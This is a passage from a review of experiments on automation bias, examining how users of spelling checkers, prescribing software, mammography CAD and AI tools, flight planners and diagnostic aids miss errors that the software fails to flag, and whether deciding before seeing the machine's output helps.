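Two other experiments with students found no such damage, and the differences between them and Galletta's letter may explain why. In *But spell checker always corrects witch words eye misspelled*, 64 college students, some with a spelling checker and some without, corrected someone else's story and then wrote their own from a picture. The second task was human-first, because the checker had nothing to mark until the student had written something.

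Students made fewer spelling errors in their own stories when they used the checker, but not fewer homophone errors, where the writer uses a real word that sounds like the intended one. A checker that only looks for non-existent words can't detect these. The experiment reported no increase in homophone errors, but it could have missed a small one because such errors are fairly rare in a short story and the number of writers was modest.

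In a questionnaire, poor spellers were more likely than good spellers to say that they put less effort into spelling when they had a checker. This seems sensible for them, since they also gained most from the checker when correcting the prepared story. But some of the hospital prescribers described the same reaction, and it happens while the person is still writing. If it also made poor spellers less careful about homophones, the checker would not catch the resulting errors.

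In *Spelling and grammar checkers*, 65 students, from freshmen to graduate students, each revised two unfamiliar essays. The experimenters had planted surface errors and content errors in both. Students had the checkers for one essay and a dictionary for the other. The checkers helped them correct surface errors but made no difference to their other revisions. So the experiment found no sign that using the checkers made students read the argument less critically.

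This seems to conflict with Galletta's result, but the unmarked errors were of different types. Students would expect a spelling checker to catch "role-out", so they can take the absence of a wavy line as a sign that the word is right, but they wouldn't expect it to notice a weak argument. People may rely on a critic's silence mainly for the kinds of error they believe it checks for. The prescribing students' results loosely fit this explanation if the students saw checking interactions as the software's job and checking doses as their own.

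The explanation is a conjecture from comparing experiments with different tasks and measures, and none of them varied what people believed about a critic's scope. If it is right, the worst failures come from critics that cover less than users think. A critic that checks interactions for only some drugs would be more dangerous in this respect than one that plainly ignores interactions. Users would check for interactions themselves if they knew the critic ignored them, but if it covered some drugs, they would have no reason to check one drug pair more than another.

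### A critic that could not solve the case

The blood-bank experiments come closest to testing professionals on work they have done themselves. Before a transfusion, laboratory technologists test a patient's blood to identify antibodies that could react with the donor's blood. In *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995) compared technologists who had a critic with technologists who had no decision support. Those with the critic did the analysis themselves, and the program commented on mistakes as they worked.

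Over four cases, the technologists with the critic had a significantly lower misdiagnosis rate than the control group. The program's knowledge was incomplete for one of the four. If its users had stopped thinking for themselves, they should have done worse than the control group on that case, as the medical students did when their prescribing software failed to alert them. Instead they tended to do better. Guerlain and colleagues call this only a trend, so it is not good evidence that the critic helped on that case, but it is some evidence that the critic did no great harm.

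They attribute the result to the order of work. Because the technologists do the task themselves and get feedback on what they are doing, they have a basis for judging the computer's reasoning. Irandoust offers much the same explanation for an experiment in which users of a critic did better than users of an automated system, but that experiment had no unaided group. It seems to be the pilot study that Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (2020) describe in *Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology*. In it, 32 certified technologists used either a critic or a program that completed parts of the analysis on request, and those without the critic made 29% more errors.

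Guerlain and colleagues give that figure as an increase in errors without limiting it to any case, whereas Irandoust applies it to misdiagnoses on the case beyond the program's competence and adds that there was no statistical difference on cases the program could handle. On either account, the pilot shows that a critic can be safer than a program that does the work, but it doesn't show that a critic's user is as vigilant as somebody with no program. The evidence on that question comes from the comparison with the control group, which found a trend on a single case.

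Another possible reason for the technologists' good performance, unrelated to their vigilance, is that the critic was not silent on the difficult case. According to Irandoust, AIDA made five kinds of check. It looked for steps the technologist had carried out wrongly and for steps left out. It checked that the technologist had followed a complete protocol, which meant using independent evidence to rule out every antibody not confirmed. It also checked that the answer explained all the observed reactions and was plausible given how common such antibodies are. Most of these checks do not depend on the program finding the right answer, so it can still point out an unexplained reaction in a case it can't solve.

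A critic of this kind has a wider scope than one that compares the user's answer with a list of known dangers. The prescribing software gave the student no help when it failed to recognise a dangerous medicine. If it had worked like AIDA, it might have asked whether anyone had checked the patient's kidney function before prescribing a drug that the kidneys clear, even if no rule linked that drug to that patient. Such questions would take time, and people who got one with every order would soon dismiss them, but they would give the user something to check when a simple alert is missing.

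A critic's knowledge can also be incomplete because it lacks facts about the case. Irandoust describes a simulation by Kuilboer and colleagues in which human reviewers acted as a critic for general practitioners, using only what the doctors had entered in their records. Over 87 visits the reviewers asked for further information 90 times, and the doctors supplied it for 64% of the requests. With this information, the reviewers left 74% of their comments unchanged, altered the rest and made 15 new ones. They had at first given no warning on those 15 points, about one for every six visits, because the records lacked the information they needed.

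Kuilboer and colleagues considered a program that asks doctors for missing information, but thought doctors would be more likely to reject it because it would interrupt them more. A program that does not ask has to stay silent about anything it lacks the information to check, and the doctor cannot tell this silence from approval. The doctor often knows the missing fact, having just seen the patient, and could supply it in seconds if the screen named it. In the hospital example, a line such as "kidney function not recorded, dose not checked" would let the doctor supply the value and prevent one kind of critic miss.

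## Studies of computer second readers in medical imaging

Much of the evidence about how professionals respond to a silent machine comes from breast screening. A radiologist or another specially trained clinician, called a reader, looks at X-rays of a woman's breasts (mammograms) and decides whether to recall her for further tests. Since 1998 readers have been able to use computer-aided detection (CAD), software that scans a digital copy of the films and marks areas that might show cancer. CAD works as a second reader, checking images that a person has already read. Its critic misses are the cancers it leaves unmarked.

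### The rule that readers look at the films first

In *Computer Aided Detection*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues describe the usual procedure, in which the reader interprets the films before switching on the tool. The tool's marks should only draw attention to an area, and the reader has to judge whether it is cancer. The label of the R2 ImageChecker, a widely studied tool, carried a warning that "a user should not be dissuaded from working up a finding" because the device had not marked it.

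In one evaluation, the ImageChecker marked as many as 90% of cancers, but it put about two marks on the average case. The films of most healthy women therefore carried false marks. Unmarked sets of films were unusual, so readers had some reason to pay attention to them.

### The UK trial

Paul Taylor of University College London and his colleagues tested the ImageChecker with 50 readers: 30 radiologists, 15 radiographers and five breast clinicians. Each reader judged the same 180 cases twice, once with the tool and once without, in random order and at least a week apart. In 60 cases the woman had cancer, including 20 in which the original screening had missed it and a panel had later classed the films as readers' errors. The researchers told the readers to examine the films in the normal way before looking at the tool's marks, which were on a paper copy.

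On average the tool made no significant difference to sensitivity (the share of cancers that readers recalled) or to specificity (the share of healthy women they did not recall). Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005), in *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography*, then sorted the same decisions by what the tool had done:

| Type of case | Wrong decisions without the tool | Wrong decisions with the tool |
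|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 14.0% | 12.4% |
| Cancer, not marked | 57.1% | 59.4% |
| Healthy, no marks | 15.5% | 9.7% |
| Healthy, false marks | 18.9% | 20.0% |

Only the improvement on healthy cases without marks was statistically significant. Across all readers, wrong recalls of these women fell from 163 to 102. In these cases, the absence of marks correctly reassured readers.

Readers did 2.3 percentage points worse with the tool on the cancers it had missed, a difference that could easily be chance. These cancers were also hard for people, who missed 57% of them unaided. Across all cancers, readers had 741 misses without the tool and 724 with it. They would have had 427 if they had kept all their unaided recalls and also recalled every cancer the tool marked.

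Individual decisions changed more than the averages suggest. In about one pair of readings in six, the same reader reached opposite decisions about the same case with and without the tool. For cancers that the tool marked, 147 decisions were right only with the tool and 113 only without it. For cancers that it missed, 73 were right only with the tool and 89 only without it. Alberdi and colleagues calculated that a contrast this large would arise about 3% of the time if the tool's output made no difference. Their test treated every decision as independent, although each cancer contributed up to 50 of them, so the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. Many of the changes were probably due to the inconsistency that readers also show without any software.

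### A test set full of the tool's misses

The trial included only about 15 cancers that the tool had missed, and in most of those cases it had put false marks elsewhere. To study cancers that the tool misses, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, assembled 60 new cases, including 30 cancers. The tool had missed 20 of the cancers, putting no marks on nine of these cases and marking only the wrong areas on the other 11. Twenty readers from the trial read the 60 cases with the tool, under the same instructions as in the trial, and recalled only 52% of the cancers.

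The researchers had not planned a comparison, but the poor result might have meant only that the cancers were very hard to see. They therefore asked 19 other readers to judge the same films without the tool, and these readers recalled 68%. Six experienced readers then re-examined the cancers, knowing where each one was. From their judgements, Alberdi and colleagues concluded that six of the cancers were probably invisible on a mammogram. Without those six, the results were:

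| What the tool did | Cases | Correct with the tool | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only other areas | 9 | 55% | 67% |
| Put no marks on a cancer case | 5 | 33% | 54% |
| Put false marks on a healthy case | 12 | 92% | 87% |
| Put no marks on a healthy case | 18 | 94% | 88% |

The gap is widest for the cancer cases that the tool left unmarked. Readers with the tool missed 67% of these and readers without it missed 46%, so if the groups were comparable, nearly a third of the misses with the tool were omission errors in the strict sense. The share was 37% among Lyell's medical students, whose software always paired a missing alert with a false one. In the imaging study, readers did worse when the tool marked only the wrong areas and worse still when it marked nothing, so silence alone seems able to cause omission errors.

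The groups may not have been comparable, because the researchers added the unaided readers afterwards and could not assign people at random. The group with the tool had more radiologists (12 of 20, compared with six of 19), which should have helped it. Yet it also did worse on the cancers the tool had marked correctly, though not significantly, and it recalled fewer healthy women. Its members may have been more reluctant to recall anyone from the start, or using the tool may have made them more reluctant. If the nine-point gap on marked cancers reflects a general difference between the groups, the tool's silence would account for about 12 points of the 21-point gap on unmarked cancers.

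The 21-point figure also rests on only five cancers. With the tool, 16 of the 20 readers recalled one unmarked cancer, which was almost certainly one of the five visible ones. If so, the readers recalled the other four visible cancers about 17 times out of a possible 80.

Readers' expectations matter too. The software was the same version that had marked about three-quarters of the cancers in the trial, but the new set included so many cancers it missed that it marked only a third. Alberdi and colleagues did not tell the readers and tried to keep the change from being obvious. In each set of 60 cases in the trial, the tool had left six to 11 healthy cases and one or two cancers unmarked, so an unmarked case was cancer at most a quarter of the time. In the new set, nine of the 27 unmarked cases were cancers. Of the ten readers who later answered a questionnaire, four thought the tool had missed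 the same share of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful than in the trial because fewer were distracting.

Relying on the tool's silence was therefore more reasonable than the results suggest. The experiment shows what can happen when a tool becomes worse on the cases at hand and nobody tells its users. This could happen in a hospital after a change of X-ray machine, but the results are less relevant to a tool whose performance is stable.

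### Effects on single features

Counting recalls can hide omission errors, because a reader may overlook an unmarked cancer and still recall the woman for a harmless shadow elsewhere, which counts as a correct decision. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008), in *CAD in mammography*, built a database of the areas that readers in the UK trial had marked on their report forms. For the 45 cancers that at least one reader had missed, about 13.5% of recalls were based on an area other than the cancer. There were 196 such recalls with the tool and 196 without it.

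This analysis compared the same readers on the same films, so it avoids unmatched groups. When the tool had failed to mark a cancerous area correctly, readers using it were 4.7 points less likely to note the area at all and 3.7 points less likely to rate it as suspicious. When the tool had marked the area, they were 1.6 points more likely to note it and 2.0 points more likely to rate it as suspicious. Both changes were statistically significant. The drop of four or five points is small compared with the 21 points in the follow-up experiment. This analysis is probably the better guide to ordinary use of such a tool, although it covers few cases that the tool had left entirely unmarked.

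Alberdi and colleagues summarise two experiments by other groups that had similar results. Taplin and colleagues had 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms with and without CAD. When using CAD, the radiologists were less likely to identify visible tumours that the software had not marked. Zheng and colleagues varied the accuracy of the marks shown to seven radiologists, who missed more cancers in unmarked areas when the marks were less accurate.

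### Which readers lost by using the tool

Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, asked whether the trial's flat average concealed a gain for some readers and a loss for others. They rated the difficulty of each cancer by the share of readers who missed it without the tool. They rated each reader by

discriminating ability = sensitivity + specificity − 1

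using the readings without the tool. Someone who recalls women at random scores 0 and a perfect reader scores 1. The 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76.

Povyakalo and colleagues then fitted two logistic regressions, one to the readings with the tool and one to those without. Each estimated the probability that a reader of a given ability would recall a cancer of a given difficulty. The equations could include ability, difficulty, their squares and cubes, and products of the two. A stepwise procedure kept only the terms that improved the fit enough to justify the added complexity. The difference between the two estimates showed which combinations of reader and cancer the tool seemed to help or harm.

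The map suggested dividing the readers at a score of 0.65 and the cancers at a difficulty of one half. Using these cut-offs, Povyakalo and colleagues returned to the raw decisions:

- The 44 weaker readers recalled more of the 45 easier cancers with the tool. Their sensitivity rose by 0.016 (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.028), or about 32 recalls in nearly 2,000 decisions.
- The six best readers recalled fewer of the 15 harder cancers. Their sensitivity fell by 0.145 (0.034 to 0.257), or about 13 recalls in 90 decisions.

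As with Galletta's editors, the most capable users were the ones who lost.

Povyakalo and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. They chose the equations and cut-offs by looking at the same data they then used to measure the effect, so the confidence intervals are too narrow and the result needs testing on new readers. The six best readers may also have ranked highest partly through luck in the readings without the tool, in which case they would tend to do worse in any other session. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that this matters, because ability and sensitivity without the tool were not significantly correlated, but this is weak evidence given a p-value of 0.08 and only 50 readers.

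The 2008 analysis of single features avoided the problem by averaging ability and difficulty over both conditions. The most effective 10–20% of readers again did worse with the tool on features of moderate difficulty. The tool had marked those features correctly, so its silence cannot explain the loss. In the 2013 analysis the tool had missed 11 of the 15 harder cancers, so its silence could plausibly explain the loss there. However, when Povyakalo and colleagues analysed marked and unmarked cancers separately, neither effect was significant. The best readers probably did do worse with the tool, but how much of the loss came from its silence is unknown.

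### What readers did with the marks

Readers in the trial had to study the films as usual but also pay particular attention to areas marked on the paper copy. Ethnographers working with Alberdi's group watched readers for about a month in total, both under trial conditions and in everyday screening. They filmed the readers, asked them to think aloud, and discussed difficult cases with them afterwards.

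Some readers used the marks to help decide whether to recall a patient, not just to direct their attention. One, looking at dense breast tissue, said that without the mark she would probably have let the case go, but that "seeing the prompt I'll probably recall". Others took the absence of a mark as evidence against a recall. These examples show that readers broke the rule about what the marks were for, but there are no counts to show how often. They also don't show whether readers looked at the marks too early.

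In 2005 Alberdi and colleagues found no evidence that readers searched less carefully when the computer marked nothing. They thought it plausible that readers instead dropped findings they had already made. Looking at the films before seeing the computer's marks does not prevent this.

Looking first may have had a different benefit. Readers noticed that the tool failed to mark some obvious features, and they learned what it would and wouldn't mark. Someone who relied on the marks to find features could not have learned this. But readers could discover the tool's misses only when they saw the features themselves, so they learned little about how it performed on subtle cancers.

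Alberdi and colleagues suggest that the software should not mark features the reader has already recorded, to reduce the reader's workload. This might also discourage readers from withdrawing findings, because the absence of a mark on a recorded feature would give them no reason to be reassured.

### Modern AI that misses a cancer

Newer tools often give each suspicious area a score. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested one such tool, made by Lunit, with ten readers from the British screening programme who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 cases without AI and again with AI six weeks later. The tool scored areas from 0 to 100 and displayed those that scored 10 or more. The researchers picked cases so that the AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers and falsely marked 14 of the 20 healthy cases.

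On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The typical reader found ten of them alone and five or six with the AI. Sensitivity fell more than in any of the CAD studies, and the readers had much more experience than Lyell's or Skitka's students.

Part of the fall may have occurred because readers were less willing to recall women in general in the second round. Median specificity on the healthy cases with false marks rose from 21% to 39%, so readers recalled fewer of these women too. Everyone read without AI first, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the AI from that of reading the cases a second time. Low scores beside the marks may also have partly reassured readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy case in which the AI displayed three marks, with scores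 of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious without AI, and only two did so with it.

Taib and colleagues also tracked the readers' eyes. On cancer cases that the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second with AI and 0.47 without it. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers' view that readers searched less when the AI failed to highlight the right area, and so did not detect the cancer. Alberdi's group lacked this kind of evidence in 2005. But the fixation rate fell by only about 6%, while the number of cancers found fell by nearly half. Either readers skipped the few places that mattered, which would barely change the rate for the whole case, or some of them looked at the cancer and dismissed it.

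Hall lists three limits that the researchers acknowledged: few healthy cases without marks, a single vendor's software, and readers with little experience of AI. If carelessness builds up gradually, as Manzey and colleagues argue, these inexperienced readers had little time to become careless. They may instead have begun with high expectations of AI, or found any second opinion hard to resist when they were unsure.

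In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), an eye-tracking study published in *Radiology* a year before Taib's, radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI support. They spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. This makes the search more efficient when the AI has marked the right area, but it leaves less time for finding a cancer elsewhere. DOTmed, a trade publication, reports that low AI scores appeared to reassure these radiologists and let them move faster through normal cases.

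The Radiological Society of North America reports another experiment, in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms after an AI system suggested a category for each one. The most experienced radiologists graded 82% correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. This comparison has no unaided baseline, and a suggested category is closer to advice than to silence.

Average results can be good even when omission errors occur. Pesapane's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* notes that a week after Taib's paper, *Radiology* published one in which AI raised the cancer detection rate of general radiologists towards that of breast specialists. Both findings can be true, because the general radiologists had more to gain than screening specialists. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy* reports on a Munich study in which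 none of four commercial systems consistently improved accuracy and some increased false positives. Average accuracy does not show how many omission errors readers made, if any.

### Test sets and real screening

Two-thirds of the cases in Taib's experiment were cancers, whereas fewer than one in 100 women who attend screening has cancer. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) quotes a warning from Wolfe, a professor at Harvard Medical School, that readers miss more targets as the targets become rarer. Readers in a real clinic may therefore miss more of these cancers even without AI, which would change the baseline as well as the result. The AI's silence is also much better evidence in the clinic that a woman has no cancer. Women with clean results are much less likely than others to have cancer. Hall advises radiologists that a clean AI result may carry the highest risk of a missed cancer, and that may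 still be true of omission errors.

Imaging Technology News (2025) gives figures from a study that ran AI alone over real screening mammograms and used a state registry to find the cancers diagnosed within a year. When only elevated-risk results counted as positive, the AI flagged 14.0% of women and detected 74.4% of the cancers, while the radiologists who originally read the mammograms detected 88.6%. About one in 500 of the women the AI did not flag had cancer. These figures imply roughly six cancers per 1,000 women, of which the AI missed about 1.5.

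They also allow a rough test of whether the drop that Taib and colleagues measured could occur in ordinary screening. Suppose that radiologists found 71% of the AI's misses unaided, as Taib's readers did, and 39% with AI. They would then miss about eight more cancers in every 100. Without AI they miss about 11 in 100, and about seven of those would be among the AI's misses, so correct marks could help them find only the other four. Even if they used the marks perfectly, sensitivity would fall by about four percentage points. A hospital that used such a tool would therefore be worse off, unless readers in practice react much less strongly to the AI's silence than they did in the experiment.

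### Whether field data can detect omission errors

The large studies of the older software could not show whether its silence led readers to miss cancers. Alberdi and colleagues describe one by Fenton and colleagues, who reviewed mammogram readings for more than 200,000 women at 43 centres over four years. With computer-aided detection (CAD), radiologists recalled more women and ordered more biopsies, but found hardly any more cancers. The software's marks may have been useless, or they may have helped radiologists find some cancers while its silence led them to miss others. Povyakalo and colleagues found in the UK trial that such opposite effects can cancel out, and the balance may change with the mix of readers and cases.

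To detect omission errors in the field, researchers need to know whether the software marked each cancer and how often unaided readers find the same kind of cancer. A randomised trial could provide both. Half the women's films would go to readers with AI and half to readers without it. Afterwards, the researchers would run the AI on the unaided half, identify the cancers it missed in each group, and compare how many of these the readers had recalled. They would use a cancer registry to find the cancers that nobody found at screening.

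The size of such a trial depends heavily on the size of the effect. If readers' catch rate on cancers that the AI missed fell from 71% to 39%, as in Taib's experiment, a trial would need about 37 of these cancers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. At 1.5 per 1,000 women, that is about 25,000 women per group. A drop from 54% to 33%, as in the 2004 follow-up, would need nearly 60,000 per group. A drop of four points, closer to the result of the analysis of single features, would need about 1.6 million. A screening programme could therefore confirm or rule out a large effect, but a small one could persist for years without being measurable.

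Counting only the cancers found at screening favours the software. A cancer that a mark helps to reveal is counted immediately, but one that the reader overlooked because no mark appeared is recorded only if it causes symptoms or shows up at a later screening. Until then, the woman counts as healthy. Studies must follow women long enough to find these cancers, and even then experts must re-examine the earlier films to decide whether the cancer was visible.

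Colonoscopy is harder to study. Detection software marks possible polyps on live video while the doctor moves a camera through the bowel, so the doctor has usually not finished looking when the software responds. The software can only examine what the camera shows, and a polyp behind a fold that the doctor never inspected leaves no image to check later. Running the software over a recording afterwards would identify polyps that appeared on screen without a mark and that the doctor did not remove. To count polyps that never appeared, researchers have to repeat the examination soon afterwards, preferably with a doctor who doesn't know the first result. If silent software makes doctors inspect the bowel wall less thoroughly, they would miss polyps that never appear on screen, and a registry of polyps found and removed would not include them.

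## Experiments that compare deciding first with seeing the machine first

Colonoscopy software responds while the doctor is still looking, so neither clearly goes first. With a still image or a written plan, designers can choose the order, and several experiments have compared deciding first with seeing the machine's output first. These experiments mostly measured how people respond to wrong advice and provide much less information about faults the machine missed.

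### Three points at which a person can slacken

A doctor who uses prescribing software can become less careful before committing to an order or after the software raises no alert. The doctor can also drop a correct concern when revising the order if the software did not mention it.

Deciding first should do nothing to stop people from taking less care before they commit to a decision. It may encourage them to take less care, because a doctor who expects the software to check an order afterward can rely on that check. When the software gives its output first, the doctor knows that it will not check the final order.

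The human-first order should help most against the effect of silence, because the doctor searches at least once before learning that the machine raised no alert. If the output comes first, the absence of an alert can cut short the only search the doctor makes. The protection depends on how thorough that first search is, and the human-first order gives the doctor no reason to search again.

Doctors who decide before seeing the software's output can withdraw a correct finding when the software stays silent. Doctors who see the output first have no recorded finding to withdraw, but they may never form the finding at all. People find it hard to reverse their decisions, and *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) cites research that attributes this to sunk costs, cognitive dissonance and confirmation bias. This reluctance would make doctors who decide first more likely to keep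 a correct finding when the software is silent, but also more likely to keep a mistake when the software gives a correct warning.

### Flight plans proposed by a computer

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, studied what happens when the computer goes first. They asked 30 airline pilots, with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying, to change the routes of simulated flights that had run into bad weather. Ten pilots used each version of a planning program:

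- In the first version, pilots sketched routes on a map, and the computer worked out the fuel, arrival time and best altitudes.
- In the second, they could also ask the computer for the shortest route within limits they set on turbulence and rain.
- In the third, they had the same tools, but the computer also displayed a recommended route as soon as the case appeared.

The program treated weather forecasts as certain, and Layton and colleagues designed one case around this weakness. The computer recommended a route between two severe thunderstorms in Texas, where summer storms are notoriously volatile, without warning that the forecast might be wrong. The researchers expected some of the pilots who received the recommendation automatically to accept it. A pilot who accepted the route because there was no warning would be following poor advice and also overlooking a risk because the computer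 had not mentioned it.

The same blind spot influenced the pilots' choices in an easier case, where a line of storms blocked a flight from Portland. The computer's route passed close to the forecast edge of the storms. Nine of the ten pilots who could ask for a route chose it, as did nine of the ten who saw it automatically. Only two of the ten who sketched their own routes chose it, while six stayed further north in case the storms moved. Layton and colleagues considered all these routes reasonable, so the result shows that the proposal shaped the pilots' choices but not that it made them worse.

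The pilots who sketched were more cautious because they had to build the route one leg at a time. At one point they had to choose between turning towards the destination and continuing north, so they zoomed in on a map that showed how close the first option came to the storm. Most of the other pilots looked at the finished route on a map of the whole country, where it seemed fine. Nearly every pilot in each group had opened the radar picture, so the groups differed less in what they looked at than in the question they were trying to answer. Layton and colleagues therefore call "overreliance" a shallow label for what happened. The researchers had not predicted the cautious routes, and they admit that they had overlooked the uncertainty much as the users of the automatic version did.

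This suggests that deciding first protects people when making the decision leads them to look at the relevant evidence. It would not protect a doctor who accepts a default dose without looking at that evidence.

It made little difference whether the computer offered its route or the pilot asked for it. One pilot who asked had already studied the radar and decided to go north, and he said the computer's route was "about what I would have in mind". But he had decided only the direction, and the risk was in the details of the route.

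In another case, working without a proposal led more pilots to choose a worse route. Four of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes went south around a storm and into headwinds, compared with one of the 20 who could get a route from the computer. The southern routes used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Three of the pilots in the sketching group had never looked at the winds. A critic that checked finished routes against the wind data could have flagged the headwinds without proposing a route first, but Layton and colleagues did not test one.

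### Committing to an answer before seeing the advice

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested ways of making people think before they follow an AI's advice. Their analysis covers 199 people recruited online. Each question showed a picture of a meal, and participants had to identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI recognised the main source of carbohydrate in 75% of the meals.

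Some participants worked without the AI, and others saw its recommendation immediately, with an explanation. The rest used one of three designs meant to make them think. In one, they answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the recommendation, and in the third, they had to click to see it. The table shows how often participants chose the right ingredient to replace.

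| | No AI | Recommendation shown immediately | Designs meant to make people think |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, people with the AI would have been right about 49% of the time if they had always kept the answers they would have given alone. The three designs closed a little less than half of the gap between 8% and 49%. Participants who used them still accepted the AI's wrong choice of ingredient 48% of the time, compared with 64% among those who saw the recommendation immediately.

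These figures pool the three designs, which did not differ significantly, so we can't tell from them how much of the gain came from answering first. Some people who answered first may have answered carelessly because they knew that advice was coming, and others may have changed good first answers. The figures don't separate these two sources of error.

The experiment tested wrong advice rather than silence, but the AI's errors also involved omissions. When the AI was wrong, it had failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, so it left that ingredient off its list and recommended replacing another. Participants therefore faced an omission and a misleading recommendation together, much as Lyell's prescribing students faced a missing alert and a false one.

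The designs that reduced overreliance the most received the least favourable ratings. They also helped some people more than others. Buçinca and colleagues divided participants by how much they enjoy mental effort. Among those who enjoy it more, the share who chose the best replacement when the AI was wrong rose from 2% to 11%. Among the others, it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. Both groups, however, became much better at identifying the ingredient to replace.

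Two earlier experiments with lay people found smaller effects or none. According to Fogliato and colleagues, Green and Chen found that people who recorded a prediction before seeing an algorithm's advice did only marginally better overall. An earlier study by Fogliato's group found no difference in performance between the two orders.

### Radiologists who saw the AI before or after deciding

Fogliato and colleagues then compared the two orders with professionals, and their results cover findings that the AI missed. Nineteen veterinary radiologists examined X-rays of 40 dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present in each image. The AI gave a confidence score for every finding and put a red triangle beside those it scored at 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw this output together with the image. The other eight had to record provisional diagnoses before seeing it and could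 then revise them.

The researchers counted a finding as present if at least half of the 10 to 13 radiologists who had previously labelled the image identified it. By that standard, 91 of the 1,320 possible findings were present, and the AI missed about 16 of those 91 (18%). The table compares the two groups. Its third and fourth rows cover only the kinds of finding on which radiologists usually agree.

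| | AI output shown with the image | AI output shown after a provisional diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Findings with an AI flag that radiologists identified | 71% | 65% |
| Findings without an AI flag that radiologists identified | 7% | 8% |
| Real findings missed by the AI that radiologists also missed | 27% | 25% |
| False AI flags that radiologists accepted | 41% | 36% |
| Median time per image | 152 seconds | 139 seconds |
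| Images on which radiologists found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

The figures in the second row are weak evidence that silence had little effect, because only about 16 of the roughly 1,175 unflagged findings were real. A group that overlooked all 16 would have scored just 1.4 points lower than a group that found them all.

The third row comes much closer to measuring omission errors, and it shows almost no difference between the orders. The radiologists who decided first hardly ever changed their minds, so their 25% is probably close to what they would have missed without AI, provided that expecting the AI's output hadn't made them careless. Seeing the AI's silence early therefore seems to have caused few extra misses in the other group. But the figures come from a handful of findings. Judging by the standard errors, the true difference could be anywhere from about 14 points in favour of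 seeing the AI early to about 18 points in favour of deciding first. A loss as large as the 32 points in Taib's mammography experiment is therefore unlikely, but a loss half that size is still possible.

The AI's silence may still have had some effect on findings that scored just below its threshold. Of the findings it scored between 55% and 59%, too low for a red triangle, the radiologists who saw its output with the image identified 20%, and those who had decided first identified 25%. Just above the threshold, the radiologists who saw the output with the image identified more, 48% compared with 40%. The five-point gap below the threshold could be due to chance, and Fogliato and colleagues don't report how many of these findings were real.

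The eight radiologists who decided first changed only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses. They withdrew 18 findings that the AI had not flagged, about 2% of the roughly 770 such findings they must have started with, judging by the percentages in the table. They added 47 findings that the AI had flagged, about 10% of the flagged findings they had at first left out. A missing flag was thus much less persuasive than a flag, and neither was very persuasive.

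We don't know how many of the 18 withdrawn findings were correct. Most of the findings that radiologists made without an AI flag were wrong by the majority standard, because there were few real ones to find. If the radiologists withdrew findings roughly at random, about two of the 18 would have been correct.

Committing first may also have required less of the radiologists than it seems to, because the form started with every finding marked "no" and 0% likely. Leaving an entry unchanged recorded that finding as absent, so they could have completed a provisional diagnosis without considering all 33 findings. About three-quarters of the likelihood estimates stayed at 0%. Most findings really were absent, so this doesn't prove that anyone was careless, but the provisional diagnoses are poor evidence of a full search.

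Deciding first did not measurably slow the radiologists. They averaged 191 seconds per image, compared with 189 for those who saw the AI's output with the image, although individuals varied so much that a moderate difference could have gone undetected. But those who decided first rated the AI's help with speed at 2.5 on a seven-point scale, while the others rated it at 4.2. Fogliato and colleagues think that having to reopen a finished diagnosis feels like an interruption. If so, people who have to record a provisional answer may enter one hastily to get to the machine's output, which would defeat the purpose of the requirement.

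The two groups also reacted differently when the AI had not flagged something they had found. Radiologists who saw the output with the image said they would ask a colleague about 11% of these findings, compared with 6% for those who decided first. For findings that need immediate care, the figures were 22% and 9%. The differences are uncertain, because some radiologists never asked for a second opinion. If they are real, deciding first makes people more confident when the machine is silent. This helps when they are right, but when they are wrong, they lose the chance for a colleague to correct them.

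### Pathologists who worked alone and then with AI

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, recorded experts' estimates before showing them any AI output, but did not vary the order. They asked 28 pathology experts, mostly pathologists with more than 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later the experts assessed the same images again with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round they had ten seconds per image for half of the images.

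With the AI, the experts' mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without time pressure and from 15.3 to 12.2 under time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells for a common type of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI, or about 7%, a wrong AI estimate led an expert who had been right alone to a wrong answer. In 29 others, a correct AI estimate led an expert from a wrong answer to a right one. The difference between 38 and 29 could easily be due to chance.

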